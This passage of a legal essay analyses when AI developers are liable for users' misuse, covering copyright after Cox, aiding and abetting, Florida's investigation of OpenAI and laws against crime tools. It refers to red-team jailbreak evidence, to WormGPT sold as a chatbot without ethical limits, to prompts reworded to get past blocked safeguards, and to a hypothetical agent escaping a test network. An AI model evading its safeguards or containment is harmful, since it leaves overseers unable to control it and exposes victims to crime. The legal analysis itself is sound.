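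Testing is more useful when the publisher already has evidence that the company encouraged infringement. If the company advertised free paywalled stories, a tester could enter the exact request from the advertisement and get the story. The company then couldn't dismiss its advertisement as an empty boast, and the publisher would have evidence that people who followed it could infringe. The closer the tester's prompt is to something the company suggested, the more the output helps the publisher. Cohere's demo included a prefilled request for a summary of technology news. That encourages people to use Command for news, but a prefilled request for the full text of a named article would have come much closer to encouraging infringement.

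Under *Cox*, safeguards are also good evidence for the defendant, because the Court counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as efforts to discourage infringement. The music publishers had used Anthropic's guardrails against it, but a developer could now cite such guardrails as evidence that it wanted to stop infringement. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*, the court approved an agreement in January 2025 that required Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics. Because Anthropic had to comply, the guardrails it maintained after that date are weaker evidence of what it wanted than any it had built before the publishers sued.

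### How the New York Times court distinguished *Sony*

A year before *Cox*, OpenAI and Microsoft had argued that *Sony* protected them because their chatbots had substantial lawful uses. Judge Stein rejected this in the same April 2025 ruling in which he accepted the Times's elicited examples as enough to start a lawsuit. The Southern District of New York records his reasons:

- *Sony* and *Grokster* reached the Supreme Court after trial or summary judgment, while the Times had only filed a complaint.
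- The Supreme Court had not ruled out liability for a company that knowingly made a material contribution to infringement.
- Sony's contact with its customers ended when it sold them a recorder, while OpenAI has an ongoing relationship with users because its models answer their prompts.
- Sony had not built the Betamax out of other people's programs, while OpenAI had allegedly built its models from the publishers' articles.

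*Cox* removed the second reason. The first is now much less useful, because a complaint that alleges only knowledge and material contribution would fail even if every allegation were true.

The developer's ongoing relationship with its users distinguishes it from the seller in *Sony*, but not from the internet provider in *Cox*, which also kept serving its customers. Ochoa criticizes the *Cox* majority for ignoring this difference between products and services. Sony couldn't take back a recorder when it learned that the buyer was pirating films, but Cox could cut off a subscriber. He seems right that this affects how much blame a company deserves. But the majority knew that Cox had continued to serve these subscribers and still ruled for it, so a lower court can't treat the relationship as enough for liability.

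The copied articles better distinguish OpenAI from Cox, because Cox had carried songs between other people's computers and had never supplied any. Stein compared OpenAI with the defendant in *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), which had made an unauthorized film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold it to distributors who arranged for theaters to show it. The Supreme Court held the filmmaker liable, and Stein emphasized that the filmmaker had supplied the work itself, not just the means of copying it.

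In *Cox*, however, Thomas cited *Kalem* for a different fact, that the filmmaker had advertised the film for infringing showings. On that reading, a plaintiff suing OpenAI would need evidence of similar advertising. If OpenAI supplied the articles, the more natural claim is that it copied them itself, which is direct infringement and doesn't require proof of intent.

### Claims that plaintiffs dropped

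*Cox* quickly affected AI cases. On 20 April 2026, less than four weeks after the decision, the music publishers in the first case against Anthropic dropped two claims and gave up the right to bring them again (Concord Music Group, *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice*, 2026). The claims were for contributory infringement and for vicarious infringement, a separate kind of liability that depends on control and profit.

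The notice gives no reason. Complete Music Update's *Music publishers suing Anthropic have also dropped some of their claims* (2026) says *Cox* was the likely cause, and the timing supports this for the contributory claim. *Cox* explains the withdrawal of the vicarious claim less fully, because the Court didn't rule on vicarious liability. The publishers may have wanted to focus on Anthropic's own copying, since the two sides were then preparing for summary judgment.

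OpenAI asked Judge Stein to reject the New York Times's contributory infringement claim, arguing that the newspaper couldn't prove intent. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* reports that the Times dropped the claim instead of defending it and proposed a new one against Microsoft. The new claim alleges that Microsoft built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it to train OpenAI's models on copyrighted works.

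The new claim was a reasonable attempt to fit the tailoring test, because a platform built for one customer and one task has fewer lawful uses than a chatbot. The infringer would also have been OpenAI, which had allegedly copied articles for training, rather than a chatbot user, so the Times would not have needed its elicited examples to show what users did.

The Daily News Plaintiffs (2026), eight regional newspapers with a related suit, also asked to rewrite their contributory claims. They described *Cox* as a change in the law that came mid-case.

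In August Stein refused both requests. He held that the newspapers had not shown "good cause" for amendments so late in the litigation, according to MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). The ruling was about timing and did not decide whether Microsoft's platform was tailored to infringement. Another publisher could bring a similar claim in a new case.

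Judge Stein also dismissed with prejudice the newspapers' old contributory claims over users' infringement. But he dismissed another publisher's contributory claim over newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. That publisher, Ziff Davis, could try again if it found evidence that OpenAI had encouraged infringement with those models.

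### Claims that survived

Some contributory claims have continued after *Cox*, including one against an AI developer. Three authors sued NVIDIA over its toolkit for building language models. They alleged that the toolkit included small programs customers could use to download The Pile, a collection of text that contained about 196,640 books from a pirate library. NVIDIA (2026) argued that the toolkit had many legitimate uses, and that the authors accused it only of knowing what the toolkit could do and not stopping customers from misusing it.

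In May 2026 Judge Tigar let the claim proceed on both grounds that *Cox* allows. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* explains that he considered the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit. The authors suing NVIDIA alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, which would make them tailored to it. Judge Tigar also held that writing and distributing the scripts could count as inducement, even if NVIDIA had never advertised them for infringement.

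This is the most useful ruling for plaintiffs so far because it suggests that they can sue over one harmful feature of a lawful product, but it would be hard to extend to a jailbreak. Somebody had to write the scripts, whereas a chatbot's developer does not write a feature that reproduces an article when a user pastes in a certain odd paragraph. If plaintiffs could treat each harmful output as a separate product with no lawful use, any product used to infringe would count as tailored to infringement, including a Betamax used to copy a film.

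NVIDIA may still win on the facts. It argued that it had trained one of its own models on parts of The Pile other than the books. If customers could lawfully use the scripts to get those other parts, then the scripts had a lawful use.

Six days after *Cox*, another California court allowed a claim against Twitter (now X) by a photographer who had sent more than 100 notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the court distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored the notices. The law firm tentatively concludes that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement.

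That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion. Cox's warnings helped show that it had not induced anyone, but doing nothing isn't encouragement. Thomas wrote that knowledge of infringement and "insufficient action to prevent it" can't be enough. Ignoring a notice might help show that a company welcomed infringement, but only alongside other signs that it did. A developer would still be unwise to ignore notices, because some judges are evidently looking for ways to distinguish *Cox* when a defendant has behaved badly.

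In Disney and Warner's copyright case against Midjourney, an AI image generator, Midjourney asked for judgment under *Cox*. The studios replied that their complaints were full of allegations that Midjourney intended to facilitate infringement, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney answered that the studios had pieced together conclusory allegations and the conduct of third parties, none of which amounted to clear encouragement (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). A picture of a Disney character might show encouragement if Midjourney had displayed it in its own advertising, but not if the studios' lawyers had requested it.

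### What *Cox* leaves open

*Cox* concerns liability for someone else's infringement, so a developer is still liable for copying it does itself. The writers suing OpenAI, for example, asked for partial summary judgment in September 2026 (Class Plaintiffs, 2026). In such cases, elicited outputs are still useful evidence of what the developer copied.

The main question about outputs is then whether the user or the developer made the copy. If a court accepts that users cause the outputs, as Anthropic has argued, the developer isn't the direct infringer, and *Cox* will usually protect it from contributory liability too. The publisher would have to sue the users, who may be hard to find and unable to pay. A judge who dislikes that result may be more willing to hold that the developer made the copy, as the Munich court did with GEMA's song lyrics.

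A plaintiff can also still claim vicarious liability, which doesn't require knowledge or intent. The company must have been able to supervise the infringement and have benefited from it financially. A company that hosts a chatbot can filter outputs and close accounts, so the plaintiff has a good argument that it could supervise. Financial benefit is harder to prove. The appeals court in *Cox* rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and a chatbot company that charges a flat fee can make the same argument. The plaintiff would need evidence, perhaps from a customer survey, that people subscribed because they could get copyrighted text. A tester's output can't show why customers subscribed.

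Trademark law has a different rule. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier can be liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that this closely resembles the rule the Court rejected in *Cox*, and predicts that defendants will now challenge it. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes trademark law as different from copyright and patent law, where the Court narrowed liability in 2026.

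The difference could decide a suit by the bank in the worked case. Suppose the fraudulent customer's message infringed the bank's copyright by copying the text of a real security alert, and infringed its trademark by using its name. Knowingly leaving his account open isn't enough to make the company liable for the copyright infringement, but it may meet the *Inwood* standard for the trademark infringement, at least for what he did after 10 May.

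### Whether the reasoning should spread

*Cox* doesn't decide whether a developer was negligent, because a negligence claim doesn't require proof that the company wanted anyone to do wrong. But lawyers for AI companies are likely to cite the decision outside copyright. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine it coming up in disputes about AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it.

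The best argument for extending it is that dual-use products raise the same problem in other fields. If a company had to pay whenever it knew that some customers would misuse its product, it might withdraw the product or restrict it for everyone, including the honest majority. Ochoa also sees no good reason why general principles of secondary liability should differ between copyright and trademark law.

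But Thomas relied heavily on Congress's silence in the Copyright Act, and this argument has no force where judges made the law. State courts developed most of the law of negligence and product liability themselves, and they don't need Congress's permission to hold a company responsible for its own conduct. *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case*, a Bloomberg Law commentary, says that an appeals court should explain the rationale for its rule and anticipate its implications, and suggests that the rule in *Cox* may be harder to apply than it looks. Without that explanation, a judge can't easily tell which facts the Court thought essential, which is another reason for caution about using the rule elsewhere.

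Cox is a poor guide to a chatbot company's liability for two reasons. First, the Court noted that internet providers can't tell one user of a connection from another and can't directly control what people do online. A chatbot company can often do both, and its own model composes the harmful text. Second, the harm is different. A record company that can't sue an internet provider loses money but can still sue the people who copied its songs, while a family whose child has died after months of conversation with a chatbot may have nobody to sue except the company.

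A court could sensibly adopt one part of *Cox* and reject the other. Knowing that some customers will misuse a product is different from wanting them to, whether the misuse is copyright infringement, fraud or violence, so a judge in any field can refuse to infer intent from a jailbreak transcript. But the restriction of liability to inducement and tailoring is a choice about copyright remedies, and a court would need a separate reason to apply it to a claim that a company carelessly contributed to someone's injury.

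## Aiding and abetting a user's crime or tort

Justice Sotomayor thought copyright owners should be able to sue companies for aiding and abetting infringement, but the majority in *Cox* refused to allow it. Outside copyright, helping someone else do wrong is a familiar ground of liability. Prosecutors can use it against anyone who helps with a crime, and victims can often use it against anyone who helps with a tort such as fraud. They have to prove three things:

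1. Someone else, the principal, committed the crime or tort.
2. The defendant gave the principal substantial help.
3. The defendant took part consciously. For a crime, this means it intended the crime to succeed.

Elicitation evidence mostly concerns the assistance element of aiding and abetting. A tester who gets a chatbot to plan a robbery has shown what kind of help it can give, but nobody commits the robbery, and the test doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted to help a robber.

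Even ordinary help can make someone liable if their participation is clear. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a burglar killed a doctor who had surprised him. Linda Hamilton, who lived with the burglar, had kept his accounts and typed the letters he needed to sell what he stole. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing, though she had known nothing about it in advance, because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she had helped with. A plaintiff suing a developer may therefore not have to prove that the developer knew about the particular injury, but she must prove that it knowingly joined in some wrongdoing, as Hamilton had for five years.

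The Supreme Court uses *Halberstam* as its guide in civil cases. The law firm Rieders Travis quotes the Court describing the criminal and civil rules as roughly similar but not identical. In civil cases, courts are more willing to accept knowledge and substantial help as enough, without proof that the defendant wanted the wrong to happen.

### When a seller becomes a participant

Two cases from the 1940s are still the usual starting point for deciding whether a supplier is liable for a customer's crime. Both were about conspiracy, which requires an agreement, but courts also use them to decide when a supplier has aided a crime.

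In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the government prosecuted people who sold sugar, cans and similar goods to illegal distillers. Some of the sellers knew what the buyers were doing. The Supreme Court upheld the reversal of their convictions. It reasoned that a person can't join a conspiracy without knowing about it, and that knowing a buyer will use sugar illegally doesn't prove the seller knew the buyer was conspiring with others.

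In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company. The company sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people, who was passing it to addicts and dealers. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 the company was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine.

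The company had also encouraged Tate. It gave 50% discounts on narcotics and sold tablets in lots of up to 5,000, when many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that doctors convicted of drug offenses were using it as a supplier. The company stopped selling lots of 5,000 but kept selling Tate 1,000 tablets at a time. After one order in 1939, it sent him a letter with a red sticker, suggesting that he think of his future needs and take advantage of its discounts. He ordered another 1,000 three days later.

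The Court held that the company had gone beyond knowing about Tate's business and tolerating it. It had joined "both mind and hand with him", and it made profits that it knew could come only from his illegal sales. The kind of goods also mattered. A large order for morphine can prove that the seller knows the buyer is acting illegally, while a large order for sugar is at most suspicious. The Court drew the same contrast between hunting rifles and machine guns, which private buyers normally want for crime. But it said that not every knowing sale is enough, even of restricted goods, and in a footnote it left sellers fairly broad latitude if they don't encourage the buyer.

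A general-purpose chatbot is more like sugar, an ordinary good, than morphine, a restricted one. Elicitation evidence could help a prosecutor argue that one of the chatbot's abilities is more like morphine. If an uplift study found that a model greatly helps novices make a nerve agent, and the developer had restricted that ability to approved laboratories, the developer would have good reason to suspect a customer who kept trying to get it. But the study wouldn't show that any such customer existed. Direct Sales lost because of one customer's orders and its own sales methods, and the equivalent evidence against a developer would come from account records and emails.

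### Social media and a terrorist attack

In January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) explains that they sued under a federal statute that lets American victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that ISIS recruited and raised money on the companies' platforms, and that the companies knew this but removed too little of its content.

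The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). ISIS had used services open to everyone, and the companies' algorithms recommended its videos to people likely to watch them, as they did with cooking videos. The family had not shown that the companies gave ISIS special treatment or had any close connection with the Reina attack. Failing to remove ISIS was an omission, and an omission rarely counts as aiding unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.

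The Court considered the help and the state of mind together, so a plaintiff with weak proof of one needs stronger proof of the other. It left open the possibility that a company could be liable for a whole campaign of wrongdoing, even without a link to a particular attack, if its help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". A company that supplied unusually dangerous goods to terrorists might also be liable. In a short separate opinion quoted by the law firm Akerman, Justice Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects".

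The family's allegations, like the notices in *Cox*, concerned real misuse. If those allegations weren't enough to support an aiding and abetting claim, a plaintiff who has only a red team's report should lose too.

### American guns in Mexico

Mexico sued seven American gun makers in 2021 over guns that traffickers had bought in the United States and taken to drug cartels. It mainly accused the makers of failing to take reasonable care, which would normally be a negligence claim. But a 2005 federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns.

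The statute has an exception for a maker that knowingly violates a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation causes the harm. Aiding and abetting someone else's illegal sale can count as such a violation. Mexico therefore had to argue that the makers were accomplices of dishonest gun dealers, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the justices unanimously held that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged this. An accomplice must do something to further the crime and must intend to help it succeed. The Court adopted Learned Hand's description of someone who takes part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". It considered three sets of allegations:

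- *The makers supplied dealers they knew were breaking the law.* Mexico didn't name these dealers, and the makers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers. It had plausibly alleged only that makers knew some unidentified dealers often broke the law, which the Court treated as indifference.
- *The makers didn't control their distributors and dealers.* They could have banned bulk sales, for instance. The Court accepted that a responsible company might do so, but held that this was another omission, as in *Taamneh*.
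- *The makers designed and marketed guns to attract cartels.* Colt sold a pistol with the face of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata on it. Such guns might also appeal to millions of law-abiding customers.

Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

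The third set of allegations included a complaint that criminals could remove the guns' serial numbers. This was the allegation most like a jailbreak transcript, because it concerned a safety feature that someone could defeat and the maker could have made stronger. The Court held that even this didn't show that the makers had joined with criminals.

A chatbot company is in a weaker position than the gun makers in one respect, because it usually deals with its users directly and may know which account is asking for help with a crime. A plaintiff who can name the account and prove that staff had read its conversations has the kind of detail that Mexico lacked.

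Developers also lack the statutory protection that gun makers have. *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, argues that companies have no incentive to reduce the harm they cause other people if the harmful activity is profitable, and that tort law can give them one. That is a serious objection to a narrow accomplice rule for guns, where the statute blocks most negligence claims, but it is less serious for AI, because someone injured with a chatbot's help can still sue for negligence. A judge should reject a developer's comparison to *Smith & Wesson* in a negligence case, since the Court was deciding who counts as an accomplice, not who has been careless. Even gun makers don't have complete protection, as the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* indicates.

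### When the model writes the help itself

Twitter's users wrote the ISIS posts, but ChatGPT composes its own answers. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, relies on this difference. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), he said that "AI is not a silent tool" and that it answers the questions and "picks the hour".

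He is right that this weakens part of the *Taamneh* defense. It is hard to call a detailed answer to a criminal's question an omission. The answer may also closely fit the criminal's plan, whereas the recommendation algorithms in *Taamneh* treated ISIS's videos like anyone else's. A plaintiff therefore has a better argument that the company gave substantial help.

The plaintiff still has to prove that the company consciously participated in the user's crime or tort. If no employee saw the conversation, nobody at the company knew whom the model was helping. Courts treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but a model isn't an employee. To hold the company responsible, a court would have to decide that a program can "know" something on its developer's behalf.

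If a court did take that step, elicitation evidence would matter much more. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester might get one to write that the user seems to be planning a shooting and then answer his question anyway. The record from the real conversation would be more useful than the tester's. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety group Apollo Research, recommended to a Senate hearing that companies preserve AI agents' reasoning. Even with that record, the plaintiff would be showing that the model had produced a warning, and calling this the company's knowledge seems a stretch if the company could not have seen the warning in time. If the company had software that read the reasoning and raised alerts, the plaintiff could make the simpler argument that someone ignored an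 alert.

In the worked case, this claim could help the second fraud victim, because courts that reject negligence claims over lost money do allow claims for fraud. She would first have to show that the customer used the model for her fraud, after an employee had linked him to the earlier one on 10 May. Her chances would then depend on why his account was still open:

| What happened between 10 and 24 May | Strength of an aiding and abetting claim |
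|---|---|
| A busy support team forgot to close the account | Weak, because this was careless but nobody chose to help him |
| A manager kept the account open because the customer paid $200 a month | Arguable, because the company knowingly went on supplying him but didn't encourage him |
| A salesman offered him a bulk discount and reworded prompts that the safeguards had blocked | Strong, and close to *Direct Sales* |

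The red team's 30 successes hardly matter to any of these, because the customer's own conversations show what the model wrote for him.

### A murder manual and the First Amendment

In 1993 a contract killer named James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him. Perry had followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a book from a small publisher called Paladin. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

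Paladin argued that the First Amendment barred the suit regardless of what the company had intended. To get a ruling on that question, it formally agreed, for the purposes of its motion only, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders, and that it had helped Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court reversed the decision and allowed the case to proceed towards trial. Although the First Amendment protects general arguments that breaking the law is justified, the court held that it doesn't protect someone who gives detailed instructions for murder and intends criminals to use them. The parties later settled.

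If a tester got a chatbot to write a page very like one in *Hit Man*, the resemblance would do little to show that the developer is liable as Paladin could have been, because no developer is likely to stipulate, as Paladin did, that it intended to help murderers. The court thought a jury could find intent even without the stipulation, partly from the way Paladin promoted the book and from the book's lack of any real lawful use. Neither reason applies to a general-purpose chatbot. The court also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability when a speaker merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse the information. If that warning applies to chatbots, a plaintiff suing over a model's words might have to prove intent even for a claim that normally requires less, and elicitation evidence would rarely be enough to prove it.

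OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in the suit that Vandana Joshi brought over the Florida State University shooting. Joshi told the court that OpenAI can't use it to shield its conduct, according to Law360. "Conduct" is a sensible word here, because a claim that OpenAI should have closed an account or alerted someone doesn't depend much on what ChatGPT was free to say, unlike a claim that ChatGPT should not have answered a question about when the student union was busiest.

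Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In the Garcia case over a teenager's suicide, Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. OpenAI could also rely on its users' right, and that argument seems fairly strong for facts that anyone can find in a library. But if OpenAI says the answers are its own speech, it will be harder for it to use Section 230, which covers only other people's information.

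### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), relied on a state law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), Uthmeier said that investigating a language model was "uncharted territory" and that any charge against the company would depend on its internal policies and training materials.

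The office later extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and about whether neighbors could hear a gunshot. The date of each question matters because someone who helps only after a murder hasn't aided it, though helping to hide it may be a separate crime.

Florida's standard jury instruction on accomplices requires a conscious intent that the crime take place, so convicting OpenAI as an accomplice in the university shooting would take more proof than the announcement suggests. A test in which ChatGPT helped someone posing as a gunman couldn't prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a real shooting to succeed. An executive who had read the results and released the model anyway would probably have been reckless, but recklessness isn't enough to make someone an accomplice. Such evidence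 would better fit a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which in Florida means roughly a reckless disregard for human life, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the model's answers caused the deaths.

The subpoena seems designed to find out what staff knew and how they were supposed to respond. It asked for policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others and on cooperation with police. It also asked for a list of ChatGPT employees and for organization charts from three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. The published list doesn't mention red-team reports, but prosecutors would want those too, to show which dangers staff had been told about.

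The investigation was still under way in September 2026. That month, Uthmeier made a filing that seeks to prevent OpenAI development, but it is part of the state's civil suit (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

### Proposals for new laws

On 8 September Uthmeier called for a Florida law that would make companies criminally liable when their AI products take part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the law would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the product. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and suspension of the company's business in Florida. Nobody had drafted a bill at the time, and lawmakers can't consider one until March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

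Uthmeier's office hasn't said what state of mind prosecutors would have to prove, but he said it was looking at executives' involvement and asked, "What intentionality was there? How aware were they" (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). The usefulness of elicitation evidence depends on which state of mind the law requires. If it requires intent, a red-team report will seldom be enough. If it requires knowledge that the model helps with this kind of crime, a report from before the crime could prove it. If it requires no guilty mind, prosecutors would need only the criminal's own conversation, though courts often read a mental-state requirement into a criminal statute that doesn't mention one.

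On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill about AI agents that hack other systems. Hawley said that it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. The bill would still have to pass Congress, and most of the other Republicans at Hawley's hearing stressed competition with China.

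Such a law would fill a gap. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network on its own, against its user's wishes, there may be no human principal whom the developer aided. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, said that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Elicitation evidence would then be useful only for showing how the agent behaves.

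Elicitation evidence best fits a recklessness standard. Suppose a developer's own testers watched an agent escape from a test network in 40 of 100 runs, and managers connected the agent to the internet the next day without a fix. The testers' report would show that the managers knew of the risk, and the date would show that they disregarded it. An outsider's test six months later would not show what the managers knew or disregarded when they connected the agent.

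Other senators have discussed a broader duty. In September, negotiators were reportedly considering requiring AI companies to mitigate *known* major risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a version in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. These were reports of negotiations, so the wording could change completely. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

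Under a duty to address "known" risks, a company's red-team report would be direct proof that it knew of the risk, because the duty would concern a kind of danger and not a particular criminal. A duty to take reasonable steps would be closer to negligence, so even a good outside test might help show what the company should have found. Either duty could also affect aiding and abetting claims. The Supreme Court said in *Smith & Wesson* that omissions rarely count as aiding and abetting without an independent duty to act, and a plaintiff could argue that Congress had created one. She would still have to prove that the company consciously took part in the user's wrongdoing.

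## Criminal offences for making or supplying tools for crime

A prosecutor who accuses a company of being an accomplice has to show that somebody committed a crime with its help. Some laws remove this requirement by punishing whoever makes or supplies a criminal tool, even if nobody uses it. In Britain, someone who sells a password-stealing program can go to prison even if the police arrest the customer before the customer runs it.

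Almost anything can be used to commit a crime, and a burglar's screwdriver may be identical to a carpenter's, so legislators need a way to separate criminal tools from ordinary ones. Most laws distinguish them by what the maker designed the tool for, what the supplier wanted people to do with it, or how people are likely to use it. Red-teaming mainly shows what a tool *can* do, which isn't enough on its own to meet any of these tests.

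### Germany's law on hacking tools

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, which dates from 2007, makes it an offence to prepare certain computer crimes by producing, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Security professionals feared that this covered their own tools, since they look for weaknesses in clients' networks with much the same programs as attackers use.

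A program has no purpose of its own, so a court has to decide what determines its purpose. Schuster (2008) found contradictory hints on this in the legislative papers, and noted that a test based on the program's objective purpose would also cover dual-use tools. *Stellungnahme Stuckenberg*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, had argued that suitability for crime must not be enough, because even harmless everyday programs can be used to commit crimes. It cited the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing offences.

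Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). The complainants included the manager of a security company and a university lecturer who taught with hacking tools. The court held that section 202c covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending to commit these crimes. That intention must also be outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or advertising. exali's *Die Absicht zählt* explains that the court declined to take up the complaints because the complainants' conduct was not a crime.

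Suppose a red team gets a working break-in program from a general chatbot in 30 of 1,000 attempts. Under German law, this would prove only that the chatbot is suitable for crime. The same team might get the same program from WormGPT, another chatbot, but WormGPT would be a criminal tool because its seller advertised it on a hacking forum in 2023 as a ChatGPT without ethical limits.

Testing is more useful as evidence against someone who has modified a model. If a downloaded model writes working attack programs in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and a version that someone has trained further does so in 900, the difference shows what the extra training achieved. A security company might want the same ability, so the difference doesn't prove why the person did the training, but it is good evidence of their purpose if the training data contained only stolen passwords and malware.

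### Britain's "likely to be used"

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act goes further. According to the text in *Computer misuse offences*, a person commits an offence by making or supplying an article, which can be a program or data, intending it to be used for hacking. Supplying it while "believing that it is likely to be used" that way is also an offence, so a seller can be guilty even if he does not want his customers to hack.

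The word "likely" is difficult to apply to a product with many customers. Suppose a security program has a million customers and 200 of them are criminals. The chance that any particular customer will use it for a crime is 1 in 5,000, but it is practically certain that somebody will. If that certainty were enough, anyone who sold laptops would be guilty. Prosecutors in England avoid this result by following guidance to consider whether an article is widely available through legitimate channels and what lawful uses it has. The mistake is easier to make with a hosted chatbot, because a prosecutor could argue that the single service, unlike any one of a million copies, is certain to help a hacker. A court should reject this argument, since the company still supplies the service to each customer separately.

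A red-team report helps prove that the supplier knew what the article could do, but liability under section 3A depends on what the supplier believed customers would do with it. In the worked case, the fake bank messages trick people into revealing their login details, and using those details to enter an account is a crime under the same Act. On release day the company knew that a few of its many customers would get such messages, which is weak evidence that it believed any particular customer was likely to commit a crime. On 10 May an employee found out which customer had done so, and anyone who knew this and kept supplying him would be at serious risk under section 3A.

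The manager who kept the account open for $200 a month was only arguably an accomplice under American law. He would be easier to convict in Britain, where prosecutors wouldn't need to show that he wanted the fraud to succeed. To convict the company as well, they would usually have to prove that someone senior held the necessary belief, so a support worker's suspicions might not be enough.

### Pipes, scales and mirrors

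American law on drug equipment considers both an item's design and its likely use. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994) arose after officers searched Acty's home and shop and seized pipes, bongs, scales, substances for diluting drugs and advertisements for drug-related products. Federal law prohibited dealing in items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. Acty and her company argued that "intended" required proof of their own intent.

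The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held that the definition sets an objective standard. Some items qualify because of their features, as a bong does. Others, such as scales and mirrors, qualify only if customers generally are likely to use them with drugs. The statute lists evidence that a court can consider, including the seller's instructions and advertising and the item's lawful uses. The government must also prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the items with drugs, but it need not prove that the seller knew what any particular customer would do.

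General knowledge was enough here, though it was not enough against eBay over counterfeit jewelry, because the prosecution must first show that the item's primary use is criminal. A shopkeeper who sells kitchen scales to bakers would therefore not be guilty of this offence just for knowing that a few drug dealers buy them too.

As under *Cox*, a red team's success rate can't show a model's primary use, because the testers chose what to ask. A prosecutor would need a sample of real conversations. If 60% of a product's customers were asking for fraud messages, the red team's results would help to show that those customers were getting the messages.

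### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

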